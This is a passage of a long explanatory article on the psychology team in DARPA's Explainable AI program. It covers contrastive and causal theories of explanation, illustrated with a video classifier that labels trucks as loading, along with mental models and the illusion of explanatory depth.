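# Psychological theories of explanation in DARPA's Explainable AI program

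## What DARPA asked its psychology team to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. It is also the name of a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Eleven of the twelve research teams built AI systems. The twelfth, a small group of mostly psychologists, had the job of telling the others what psychologists know about explanation.

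DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (10 August 2016), attributed the need for explanations to AI's success. Early AI programs applied hand-written rules to symbols, so a programmer could print out the chain of steps as a rough explanation. Machine-learning programs, which extract their own patterns from data, worked far better but left no readable chain. DARPA wanted new techniques that would keep this performance and let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the results. Appropriate trust means relying on a system where it is reliable and doubting it elsewhere.

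### The end user and the two trucks

DARPA aimed the program at end users, people who depend on an AI system's decisions and need not know how to build one. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for bidders, described the user as an expert in the field at hand and a layperson in AI. Test participants would have average expertise in the field, and developers did not have to tailor explanations to what a particular user knew. This made testing simpler, since every participant could receive the same explanation. But the psychology team's own literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), listed inattention to users' knowledge and goals among the shared faults of earlier explanation systems.

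The day after the call appeared, program manager David Gunning briefed prospective bidders. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), give the example of an intelligence analyst searching a huge store of video and other data. A classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, labels one video "two trucks performing a loading activity" and recommends it to the analyst with an explanation. The analyst then decides whether to report it, pursue it or drop it. In his notes to the slide, Gunning explains that some recommendations will be false alarms and that the analyst has to spot them.

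The classifier could be right most of the time but occasionally apply the label to two trucks that have only stopped side by side at a checkpoint, although the slide shows no such mistake. The analyst would see the same label and recommendation on the screen in both cases. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her tell a checkpoint stop from loading.

Besides the analyst, Gunning described a second user, an operator who sends a simulated drone on missions, reads an explanation of its behavior afterwards, and decides which missions to give it next. DARPA called the analyst's problem "data analytics" and the operator's problem "autonomy".

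### Two technical areas and an evaluator

DARPA divided the research into two technical areas. Teams in Technical Area 1 had to build complete systems, each with an explainable learning component and an interface that presented the explanation to a user. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists eleven of these teams, of which five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. Their methods had little in common. According to a program update by Gunning (2017), also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the Rutgers team selected training examples to teach users what a classifier had learned, while a Texas A&M team used deep networks to make predictions and simpler models to explain them.

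Technical Area 2 covered the psychology of explanation. DARPA expected to fund one team there, probably from universities, and described the work as "primarily theoretical".

A government evaluator was separate from both areas. In August 2016 DARPA had a candidate in mind but had not made a final choice. By November 2017 Gunning could name the Naval Research Laboratory as the evaluator. The plan was for the technical teams to test their systems on problems of their own choosing for the first 18 months, while the evaluator did little direct testing. For the remaining 30 months, the evaluator would set common problems and measure how the systems performed on them.

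### Three tasks and a duty to advise

The psychology team's first task was to summarize current psychological theories of explanation in what DARPA called an information package, and to recommend which theories would be most useful. The developers were to use it to design their systems, and the evaluator was to use it to decide how to measure whether an explanation worked. The call gave only two examples of the psychology DARPA had in mind, both publications by the experimental psychologist Tania Lombrozo, on the structure and function of explanations and on their role in learning and reasoning.

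The team was then to turn those theories into a computational model, a program precise enough to generate predictions from a theory. DARPA wanted the model to predict how effective an explanation would be. For example, if the truck classifier's developers had drafted two ways of explaining the label, a working model would predict which draft would let analysts reject more of the checkpoint videos, before anyone had recruited an analyst. This would be useful because experiments on people are slow and expensive. The team never delivered the model in the form DARPA had ordered.

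The psychology team's remaining task was to validate its model. As the technical teams' systems went through their evaluations, the psychology team would compare its model's predictions with the measured results and refine the model. Gunning told bidders that the government evaluator would not test the psychological model, so the team would have to check its own predictions. It would have to do so with data from experiments designed to find out whether eleven different AI systems worked, rather than to test the model.

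DARPA also required the psychology team to consult throughout the program with developers on what makes an explanation effective, and with the evaluator on metrics. The announcement included an initial list of possible measures for the evaluator to develop further. Even with the psychology team's advice available, DARPA expected the technical teams to know enough psychology to design a good interface themselves. It excluded research on trust between people and machines, except for trust that explanations create.

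### The timetable

Proposals for both technical areas were due at noon on 1 November 2016, and bidders were to assume a start on 1 May 2017. DARPA set these milestones, counted in months from the start:

| Month | Psychology team | Technical teams |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interim draft of the summary of theories | Demonstration on their own problems |
| 12 | Final summary | Second demonstration |
| 14–16 | | First evaluation, on their own problems |
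| 24 | Computational model | Refinement and testing on common problems |
| Yearly from month 19 | Demonstration that the model predicts how well the technical teams' explanations perform | Evaluation on common problems |
| 48 | Software for the model | Software libraries and toolkits |

Bidders for Technical Area 1 had the same proposal deadline as the psychology team. Their proposals had to describe the explanation interface, the principles behind it and examples of the explanations it would generate. They were due six months before the psychology team was to start work and eighteen months before its final summary was due. DARPA therefore chose its eleven designs without the results of the psychology work it was about to commission. The final summary, if it came at month 12, would reach the developers two months before their first evaluation.

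The advice could still come in time to be useful. DARPA accepted that teams would develop their interfaces by building prototypes and trying them on users, and three of the four years remained at month 12. But the timetable made it much easier for psychology to affect how teams tested and adjusted their systems than which kinds of explanation they set out to produce.

### The team

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida led the winning team, which included researchers from the firm MacroCognition and from Michigan Technological University. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a page on Clancey's website, lists the core members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey.

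Hoffman, of IHMC, came from the study of expertise. Researchers in that field study how people become very good at difficult work and have developed methods for getting experts to set out what they know, such as drawing diagrams of linked concepts. Klein, of MacroCognition, helped found naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. Mueller, of Michigan Tech, was a cognitive psychologist with a background in computational modeling. He and Klein had published a method in 2011 for writing material that teaches people how an AI system behaves.

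Clancey, the group's computer scientist, had already worked on explanation in the 1970s and 1980s with Mycin, a rule-based program that gave advice on bacterial infections, and GUIDON, a tutoring program that used Mycin's rules to teach medical students. Mycin could answer a question about its reasoning by translating the relevant rules into English. Clancey argued in 1981 that this was not enough, because a list of rules leaves out both the strategy for using them and the medical reasons for believing them. In *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Clancey and Hoffman (2021) urged XAI researchers to learn from the older work on tutoring systems.

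A fourth psychologist, Jordan Litman, joined them to work on measurement. He had previously studied curiosity and how it differs between people, and he co-wrote the team's 2018 report on metrics.

The team differed somewhat from what one would expect from the announcement's citations. Lombrozo runs experiments on how people judge and use explanations, whereas Hoffman and Klein were known for studying practitioners at work, and Clancey for programs that teach. Gunning and Aha described the team under the heading "Naturalistic Decision-Making Foundations of XAI" and reported that it was collecting cases in which people had given or received explanations of complex systems. In *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*, Hoffman and Klein (2018) listed that collection, along with cognitive modeling and the development of measures, among the inquiries for which their reading of the literature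 had provided a basis.

### The literature review

The summary of theories exists in two versions. The earlier one, *Literature Review and Integration of Key Ideas for Explainable AI*, is dated February 2018, about three months before the month-12 deadline. The February 2019 version, by Mueller and colleagues, adds a section on experiments in which people had used and judged explainable systems. According to its preface, it also adds nearly 200 references. Hoffman's (2019) slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, give slightly different figures of 591 items, "then 152 more". The bibliography is about sixty pages long.

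Mueller and colleagues went beyond the psychology DARPA had asked for, drawing also on philosophy of science, linguistics, research on teamwork, social psychology, and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). They called the result a compendium and said it was necessarily selective. They considered only cases where an AI system reaches a conclusion that someone then has to explain to the user, as with the truck classifier. The history of explanation in AI takes up 27 pages, and the chapter on psychological theories takes up 13.

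Mueller and colleagues open that chapter by admitting that, strictly speaking, "there are no comprehensive theories of explanation in psychology", at least none that are well formed and make strong predictions. This was awkward because the team was under contract to summarize theories and then program them. They found many separate hypotheses, often with experimental support and rarely in conflict with one another. One is that people prefer explanations that cite a single cause; another is that explaining something to oneself improves understanding. The team also warned that most of the experiments had used college students solving simplified problems, or schoolchildren. Both groups are very different from an intelligence analyst with years of practice who works with a complicated machine.

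A few terms from the review's glossary are essential. A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works. Mueller and colleagues held that a good mental model helps the user interpret and predict what the system does, mentally simulate it, and know its limits. An analyst with a good mental model of the truck classifier would watch a video of people walking between two parked trucks and expect the classifier to label it as loading.

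A *local explanation* is an account of why the system gave one particular output, for example that this video got its label because a crate moved towards an open tailgate. A *global explanation* is an account of how the system works in general, which for the truck classifier might cover the features it relies on, the videos it learned from and the conditions in which it tends to fail. Mueller and colleagues observed that people tend to favour global explanations while they are learning to use a system and local ones once they are working with it. Neither kind can fully replace the other. The analyst could read a hundred local explanations without discovering that the training videos included no checkpoints, and even if she knew that, she would still have to decide about the video in front of her.

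A *saliency map*, or heat map, is a form of local explanation that marks the regions of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Hoffman was concerned that people spoke as if these maps showed what a machine "pays attention to". The review, citing Sheh and Monteath (2018), noted that researchers had largely forgotten explanations that model how an AI system works and had turned to displays of the attributes behind a classification, such as saliency maps. For the truck video, the map might highlight the two tailgates and the gap between the vehicles. If it highlights the same places when the trucks are standing at a checkpoint, the analyst learns which parts of the image affected the label but still has no reason to reject the label.

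## Explanation as an answer about causes and contrasts

The saliency map did not compare "loading" with any other label, so it gave the analyst no reason to reject "loading". She needed to know why the classifier had chosen it rather than a label that fits two trucks standing at a checkpoint. According to one long-standing theory, nearly everyone who asks for an explanation wants such a comparison. Explaining an event means giving some of its causes, and the causes worth giving are those that made the difference between what happened and an alternative the questioner has in mind.

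Philosophers and social psychologists had worked out most of the theory by the early 1990s, but few AI researchers knew it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, tried to change that in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017). He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation because he thought his colleagues were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reported four findings that he believed most of them had missed. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two selected causes, rarely the complete set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things to each other in conversation, tailoring what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

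### The fact, the foil and the difference

Every event has many causes, and people explain it by selecting only some of them. In *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, Lombrozo (2012) gives the example of Carl, who orders carrot cake instead of chocolate cake. A complete explanation would include his tastes, how tastes lead to choices, and a chain of earlier causes going back to the origin of the universe. People instead give a selected explanation, which is that carrot cake is his favorite. Cake is also delicious, but this hardly explains why Carl chose carrot over chocolate, since chocolate cake is delicious too.

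Miller adopted the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms for the two halves of the question. The *fact*, P, is what happened, and the *foil*, Q, is the alternative that did not. The question is "Why P rather than Q?" even when the speaker leaves Q out. Lipton thought such a question made sense only if fact and foil had largely similar histories, against which the differences could stand out. For example, one can ask why the classifier chose "loading" rather than "parked", but it would be hard to answer why it chose "loading" rather than "birthday party".

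In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) describes a person answering a question by working out which contrast it implies and comparing the two cases. The factor that differs between them becomes "the" explanation, while the factors they share are treated as background. Hilton's example is the question of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the implied foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual answer is that the bomb spared the Allies the heavy losses of a campaign from island to island. The war between the two countries was also necessary, but it is common to both cases and so doesn't explain the difference between them. If the foil is dropping the bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

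Hilton called his model conversational because an answer must also follow the ordinary rules of conversation by being probably true, informative, relevant and clear. An analyst who can see two trucks on her screen does not need to hear that the video contains them. Telling her could even mislead her, because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, a listener who hears an explanation of something she already understands may conclude that she had not understood it.

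### Working through the truck video

Suppose the truck classifier uses only two features of a video. (A real network combines a great many more, but two are enough to show how the reasoning goes.) Let *G* = 1 if the vehicles stand close together, and *M* = 1 if something moves across the gap between them. The classifier then follows this rule:

- "loading" if *G* = 1 and *M* = 1
- "parked" if *G* = 1 and *M* = 0
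- "passing traffic" if *G* = 0

In the analyst's video both features equal 1, and the label is "loading".

Miller recommends a definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which he states informally as three conditions. The supposed cause and the event must both be true in the actual situation, the event would not have occurred if the cause had been otherwise, and the cause must contain nothing irrelevant. Movement across the gap meets these conditions, because the label would become "parked" if *M* were 0. Closeness also meets them, because the label would become "passing traffic" if *G* were 0. Both features are therefore causes of the label. A full causal account would also include whatever brought the trucks together and the training that gave the classifier its rule.

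For the same label, video and classifier, the right answer depends on the foil, which is the alternative named in the question. If the analyst asks why the label is "loading" rather than "parked", the answer is that something moved across the gap. Closeness doesn't answer this question, because a parked pair would also stand close together. If she asks why the label is "loading" rather than "passing traffic", the answer is that the trucks are close together. Movement doesn't answer this question, because changing *M* alone never produces "passing traffic".

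The comparison with "parked" is the one that helps her, because it shows that the label depended on movement. She can then look at what moved. If it was a guard walking from one cab to the other, she has a reason to reject "loading".

Foils need not be other labels. Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, which applies to the truck video as follows:

| Kind of question | Example | Possible answer |
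|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did this video get the label "loading"? | The whole chain from the scene to the label |
| Another property | Why "loading" rather than "parked"? | Something moved across the gap |
| Another object | Why "loading" here but "passing traffic" for the next video? | These trucks are close together and those are far apart |
| Another time | Why "loading" now but "parked" a minute ago? | Someone has just walked between the trucks |

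Contrastive answers are shorter than full ones, and Lipton argued that they are also easier to find. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A full explanation of why it labels a picture "beetle" would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger, but the animal's six legs are enough to explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider". Someone who had expected "fly" would need a different answer, because a fly also has six legs. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles and flies differ in their number of eyes.

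### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. The contrast account involves both imagined causes and imagined outcomes, which are easily confused. Miller uses "counterfactual" only for an imagined change in a cause, such as the same video without the guard. He calls the imagined alternative outcome, such as the label "parked", the foil. A good contrastive explanation identifies a change in the causes that would have produced the foil.

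Mueller and colleagues support this connection by citing the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should tell people when and how an outcome would have been different. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne's hypothesis that explaining why something is what it is also means explaining why it is not something else. On Woodward's view, a good answer is also useful in other cases. For example, an analyst who knows that removing the movement would have changed the label can predict what the classifier will do with the next pair of parked trucks.

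There is some direct evidence that people think this way about causes. In an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide, after which one ball went through a gate or missed it. They judged what would have happened without the collision, and eye tracking showed that their gaze followed the path the ball would have taken. Because participants were asked to judge the counterfactual, the result is better evidence of how people imagine the alternative than of how often they do so unprompted.

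Hilton's evidence comes from studies of how people explain each other's behavior. Participants read that John laughed at a comedian, then learned whether other people laughed at this comedian, whether John laughed at other comedians, and whether he had laughed at this one before. If nobody else laughed, John differs from the comparison cases, and people should name something about him as the cause. If he laughed at no other comedian, they should name the comedian. According to Hilton, participants' answers mostly followed this logic, except for one combination of facts.

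People reason differently, however, when asked what someone is generally like. In Hilton's example, Paul helps Linda. He helps almost everybody, and almost everybody helps Linda, but he has hardly ever helped her before. When asked why he helped this time, people mostly point to the occasion. They would probably still call Paul a helpful person, because they base that judgment on what all the cases of helping have in common. Something similar should hold for the classifier, so the contrast account is strongest as a theory of local explanation.

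Researchers also use contrasts when they explain networks to one another. Mueller and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers cover part of an image to see whether the classification changes, remove part of the network, or train the same system on different data. In each case, the researchers compare the actual output with the output after a known change. Mueller and colleagues thought such comparisons could help developers move from describing a system's internal workings to giving explanations that users would find informative.

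### Do people want fewer causes or more?

A developer who accepts all this still has to decide how many causes to mention. Psychologists have results on both sides.

Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reviews experiments in which participants chose the most satisfying explanation of a patient's symptoms, either a single disease or two independent diseases. The experimenters told participants how common each disease was, and varied these figures to change which explanation was more likely. Most participants chose the single disease when the two explanations were equally likely, and even when the pair was somewhat more likely. A majority chose the pair only when it was ten times as likely. For example, if one disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and two unrelated diseases affect 1 in 10 each, about 1 person in 100 has both common diseases, ten times as many as have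 the rare one.

The preference for simpler explanations has limits. When the experimenters told participants how probable each explanation was, participants chose the more probable one even if it involved two causes. In a simplified version of the task, with clearer numbers and mechanisms, children aged four to six favored a single cause, but adults showed no preference. People seem to rely on simplicity when they are unsure of the odds. An analyst would often be unsure, because she sees one video at a time and may not know how often the classifier makes a given mistake.

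The preference for simple explanations also affected memory. Participants who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to remember the disease in that explanation as more common than it had been in the cases they saw. The error was larger when they had to explain before recalling how common the disease was.

Experiments with longer, more natural explanations gave the opposite result. The experimenters took eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, with three answers to each, and had 235 people rate one answer apiece. Answers that people found more complex got higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.49 across the 24 answers, after allowing for differences between the questions). Quality ratings were more strongly correlated with the number of separate root causes in the answer, at 0.64.

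Since those answers differed in many other ways, the experimenters ran a controlled version with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population had kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer cited exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families, and another cited longer lives and rich couples who could afford the fines. The experimenters made a third answer by joining the two. Each participant read only one answer to each question, and 75 of the 90 gave the joined answers higher average ratings than the single ones.

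Differences in how the researchers counted causes do not explain the conflicting results. In later experiments that Lombrozo reviews, participants preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, whatever the total number. For example, they liked the explanation that depression had led to poor appetite and insomnia, which had led to weight loss and fatigue. It involves three causes, but only the depression is left unexplained. The researchers who studied the Reddit answers counted nearly the same thing, causes with no stated cause of their own, and found that more of them went with higher ratings. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people tended to prefer complex explanations when they could compare them with simple ones, but this does not account for the controlled experiment, in which nobody saw two versions of the same answer.

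A better explanation is that the tasks asked for different judgments. Participants in the disease experiments had to work out which causes were really there. Every additional cause is another thing that has to be true, so for any causes A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The instructions also guaranteed that either explanation would produce the symptoms, so a second disease could not make the symptoms any more certain. The people who read about China were judging an account that somebody else had given them, and they seem to have taken its causes for granted. For them an extra cause made the outcome easier to expect. If A and B both promote an effect E, then usually

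P(E given A and B) > P(E given A).

The experimenters suggested that people may want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. If they are right, the preference for complexity should disappear when a simple and a complex answer make the outcome equally likely. They did not test that prediction, but theirs is the only proposed explanation that fits both sets of results.

A user who reads an AI system's explanation is more like the people reading about China. She is given the causes and usually cannot check them. Developers who choose designs by user ratings may therefore end up with longer explanations, even if the extra causes don't help anyone spot a false alarm. When the analyst tries to work out for herself why the classifier went wrong, she is more like the people diagnosing diseases, and she may settle on one cause too early.

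### Mechanisms and mere correlations

People also favor causes that have a plausible mechanism. In *The structure and function of explanations*, Lombrozo describes an experiment in which children and adults learned that cars of a certain size and color used less fuel. They credited the size and ignored the color, although the evidence was the same for both. They were more willing to consider color once the experimenters suggested how it might affect fuel use, for instance by affecting the driver's mood. Lombrozo also reports that when people have to find the cause of an event themselves, they overwhelmingly ask about possible mechanisms rather than about what tends to occur together with the event.

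In 2015, Nadya Vasilyeva and Lombrozo compared explanations that state a correlation with explanations that describe a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues give an example from their work in which the correlation is that people who visit a museum's portrait gallery are more likely to donate to the museum, and the mechanism is that seeing faces stimulates generous feelings towards others. Participants considered explanations by mechanism better than those that only stated a correlation. This fits Miller's finding that statistics leave people unsatisfied unless someone also explains what causes the patterns they describe.

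The finding is hard to apply to machine learning, because a classifier may have learned little besides correlations. "Workers are carrying goods across the gap" gives a mechanism, and an analyst would probably like it, but it describes how trucks are loaded, while the classifier produced the label from a rule about closeness and movement. Miller distinguishes an explanation, which gives the cause of a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The statement about workers is a justification, and in the checkpoint video it is also false. A developer who wants to use the preference for mechanisms honestly has to describe the mechanism inside the classifier, even if users find it less appealing.

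### The team's essays and the causal landscape

The psychology team gave its own account of causal explanation in "Explaining Explanation", a series of essays published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2017 and 2018. The first essay covered theory. In the second, *Explaining explanation, part 2*, Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) surveyed experimental work and stressed that causal reasoning has many forms and purposes. They argued that myths about causal reasoning had misled philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists.

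A list of causal chains by Hilton and colleagues, which Miller reproduces, shows some of that variety. In one kind of chain, each event brings on the next, as when pressing a switch sends a current to a lamp. In another, an early event only creates an opportunity, as when an electrician installs the switch that someone later presses. In a coincidental chain, one event causes another that it does not generally cause, as when a cigarette starts a house fire. The developers created an opportunity for the checkpoint error by training the classifier without checkpoint videos, and months later a guard walked between two trucks. It would be odd to call either of these events the cause and leave out the other.

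Gary Klein's *The Causal Landscape* (2018), the third essay in the series, is about complex events that people tend to reduce to a single cause. A causal landscape is a diagram that shows the many causes of an event and highlights the few that matter most. Klein's method selects those few by how much each cause contributed and how easily someone could have reversed it.

For the checkpoint error, the causal landscape might include the guard, the camera angle, the missing training videos, the lack of a "checkpoint" label, and the setting that decides which videos the system recommends. A contrast with "parked" would pick out the guard. By Klein's criteria, the missing videos would rank highest, because they mattered a great deal and the developers can supply them. The guard also mattered, but nobody can make guards stand still. So the landscape is better suited to deciding what to fix, and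 the contrast is better suited to deciding whether to believe this label. The analyst cannot retrain the classifier, though, so the only reversible factor for her may be whether she passes the video on.

The landscape addresses a weakness of the contrast account, in which a short answer can leave out everything that fact and foil have in common. If no training video showed a checkpoint, that is equally true of the videos labeled "loading" and "parked", so comparing those labels would never reveal the omission. But drawing a landscape takes judgment, and it is much easier to do after an accident than for each of several hundred videos on an ordinary working day.

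### When nobody has stated the foil

"Why P rather than Q?" is hard to answer because people seldom mention Q, the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the foil is leaving the door closed, "because she was hot" is a good answer. If the foil is turning on the air conditioning, the answer fails because being hot is a reason to do either. Lombrozo illustrates the same problem with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

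Miller replies that people are good at inferring foils from language and tone. They can also use Lipton's condition and look for an alternative whose history resembles that of the fact. A program has less information about the foil when the user has only clicked a button marked "why". It could use the classifier's second choice, which would often work in the simple truck example, but the analyst may be thinking of a checkpoint, for which the classifier has no label. Asking her to pick a foil from a menu would remove the guesswork, but the menu's wording might affect her thinking. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the phrasing of a question can bias which causes people assume. In *Explaining Explanation, Part 4*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2018) proposed letting users answer contrastive questions themselves by trying to fool the network.

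These remedies all assume that the user has a foil in mind. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, and the foil is then what they expected. But a false alarm is most dangerous when it looks right. An analyst who glances at two trucks and finds the label "loading" plausible has no question to ask. If she has already noticed the barrier and the guard's uniform, she can reject the label without an explanation. Contrastive answers on request will therefore help mainly when something seems odd to her and she cannot tell what. To help when nothing seems odd, a system would have to raise the alternative before she thought of it.

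Philosophers also disagree about whether every request for an explanation has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that some people are simply curious about how a fact fits into the world, and that the right response is to trace an unbroken chain of causes. Most authors Miller surveyed think there is always a foil, even if it is unspoken. For XAI, the practical question is whether contrasts cover what users want to know. Mueller and colleagues list ten questions that prompt people to seek an explanation, and only two have a contrastive or counterfactual form: "Why didn't it do z?" and "What would it have done if x was different?" The others include how the system works, what it will do next and how to avoid its failures. Contrastive answers might help with some of these, but a person who asks how to use a system is probably not comparing two outcomes.

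The idea that explanations rest on causes is more doubtful than the psychology team's use of the theory suggests. Lombrozo notes that causal theories have difficulty with mathematical explanations, which do not seem to involve causes. A rival view is that explaining something means showing that it belongs to a general pattern. The theories agree in most everyday cases, and Lombrozo knew of no experiment that had tried to tell them apart. The truck label could be a case where they agree, because "something moved across the gap" gives a cause and also places the video under a rule that covers many others.

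### When a bad explanation feels good

Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that people will believe an explanation is good even when its reasoning has flaws or gaps. The Reddit experiment partly supports this. Participants rated answers lower when they noticed gaps, but ratings correlated almost as strongly with how well written an answer seemed (0.79) as with how well its parts fitted together (0.82). In the follow-up, one of the answers about China relied partly on a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Participants appear to have assumed that the causes it gave were true.

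Contrastive explanations might make this worse because they are short, answer exactly what the person asked, and leave out anything that would complicate the answer. Miller allows that, if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes be preferable to a more likely one. Choosing explanations this way would defeat DARPA's aim of appropriate trust. For example, an analyst persuaded by an explanation to accept a false alarm is worse off than one who had no explanation and stayed suspicious.

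Defenders of the account can reply that it is a theory of what an explanation states, not of what feels satisfying. A contrastive explanation is a claim that a certain change would have turned the fact into the foil, and someone can test that claim. If the explanation is that movement across the gap made the difference, a developer can edit the guard out of the video and run the classifier again. If the label stays at "loading", the explanation was false, however many analysts liked it. This reply works for developers, who can run such checks before they release a system. The analyst with one video and a few minutes to decide generally cannot, and her sense that an explanation is good gives her little protection against a false one.

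## Explanation as a change in the user's mental model

Mueller and colleagues hold that a successful explanation of an AI system should enable the user to predict what it will do in given cases, including the cases it gets wrong. They compare this with science, where good explanations allow scientists to make predictions. For example, an analyst who has read an explanation of a video classifier can judge the explanation by trying to predict how the classifier will label the next video. If she can do that, and can also pick out videos that the classifier will get wrong, she has gained something from the explanation, even if she found it dull.

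On this view, the purpose of an explanation is to improve the user's mental model. The idea of a mental model goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. Two books called *Mental Models* developed the idea in 1983. In one, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by picturing situations in which the premises are true, and make mistakes when they overlook some of those situations. The other, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, was about what people know of machines and physical systems.

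*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the psychology team's report on measurement, cites a chapter of that collection that compared two ways of picturing an electric current. People who thought of the current as flowing water tended to do better on problems about batteries, while those who thought of it as a crowd passing through gates tended to do better on problems about resistors. So a mental model can be good for some predictions and poor for others.

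Mueller and colleagues use the term "mental model" much as Gentner and Stevens did, for lasting knowledge about a system. They add that users develop this knowledge partly by imagining themselves doing the system's job, which can mislead them. For example, an analyst who imagines labeling a video herself will notice a guard's uniform and may assume the classifier uses it too, even though it has no feature for uniforms.

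### How mental models go wrong

Every mental model leaves things out, but some are so simplified that they mislead the user, which Mueller and colleagues call reductive understanding. For example, the two-feature truck classifier uses movement only when the vehicles are close together. An analyst who thinks that movement always counts towards "loading" will expect that label when someone crosses the road between two distant trucks, but the classifier will label the scene "passing traffic".

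A user's mental model can also go out of date. Mueller and colleagues point out that some systems keep learning after people start using them, which makes explanation a "moving target". If the developers retrain the classifier on checkpoint videos, an analyst who has learned to expect mistakes about guards will keep predicting mistakes that no longer happen.

People are also poor at noticing that their mental models lack detail. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes the procedure. Participants learned to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four items,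 they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated themselves again after each of these stages. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that the ratings fell sharply across several studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Ratings fell much less for facts, such as national capitals, and for movie plots. They fell little or not at all for procedures, such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would have affected all of these, so the illusion seems to be mainly about mechanisms.

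Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) suspected that participants first rated how well they knew what a zipper does, and only later realized that the question was about its parts. They repeated the experiment with 83 undergraduates, a zipper and a manual air pump, and told some participants from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. The drop was about 0.6 of a standard deviation smaller in this group. They reported that it disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

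That result makes the illusion look less mysterious, but an analyst could easily make the same substitution. When asked whether she understands the truck classifier, she may say yes because she knows what it is for. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson mentions another possible cause, regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people repeat them. This may contribute, but by itself it doesn't explain why ratings of mechanisms fall further than ratings of procedures.

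Keil suggested four causes of the illusion, which Ylikoski describes, and all of them could apply to AI explanations:

- People confuse what they know with what they can read off the object in front of them. An analyst may feel that she understands the classifier while the heat map is on her screen, and be unable to say anything about it once the map is gone.
- An insight at one level feels like an insight into the levels below. "It looks for movement between vehicles" says nothing about how a network detects movement.
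- People rarely know what a finished explanation would look like, so they can't easily check how far they have got.
- They seldom have to explain things, so they have little experience of failing at it.

Other people's knowledge can add to the illusion of understanding. Wilson cites an experiment in which participants claimed to understand invented phenomena better when they heard that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to obtain. A button marked "explain" might have a similar effect on an analyst who never presses it. Pressing it may not help either, because learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone is explaining to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. A satisfaction scale that users fill in straight after an explanation could therefore measure this illusion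 along with any real gain in understanding.

Writing an explanation of one thing can make people more modest about their understanding of others. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) had participants explain one item, then rate again their understanding of it and of five items they had not explained. Ratings fell for the unexplained items too. Wilson also found this, and part of the drop remained a week later. This modesty is a useful start for the analyst, but she can't learn from it which part of her mental model is wrong.

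### Knowledge shields

A user may keep a flawed mental model even when someone shows her which part is wrong. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues found that medical students shared systematic misconceptions about difficult concepts in biomedicine. One was the belief that a heart fails because its muscle fibers have stretched too far, when the main fault is in how the fibers activate. Several smaller misconceptions about muscle supported this belief and one another, so correcting any one of them still left the others to support it.

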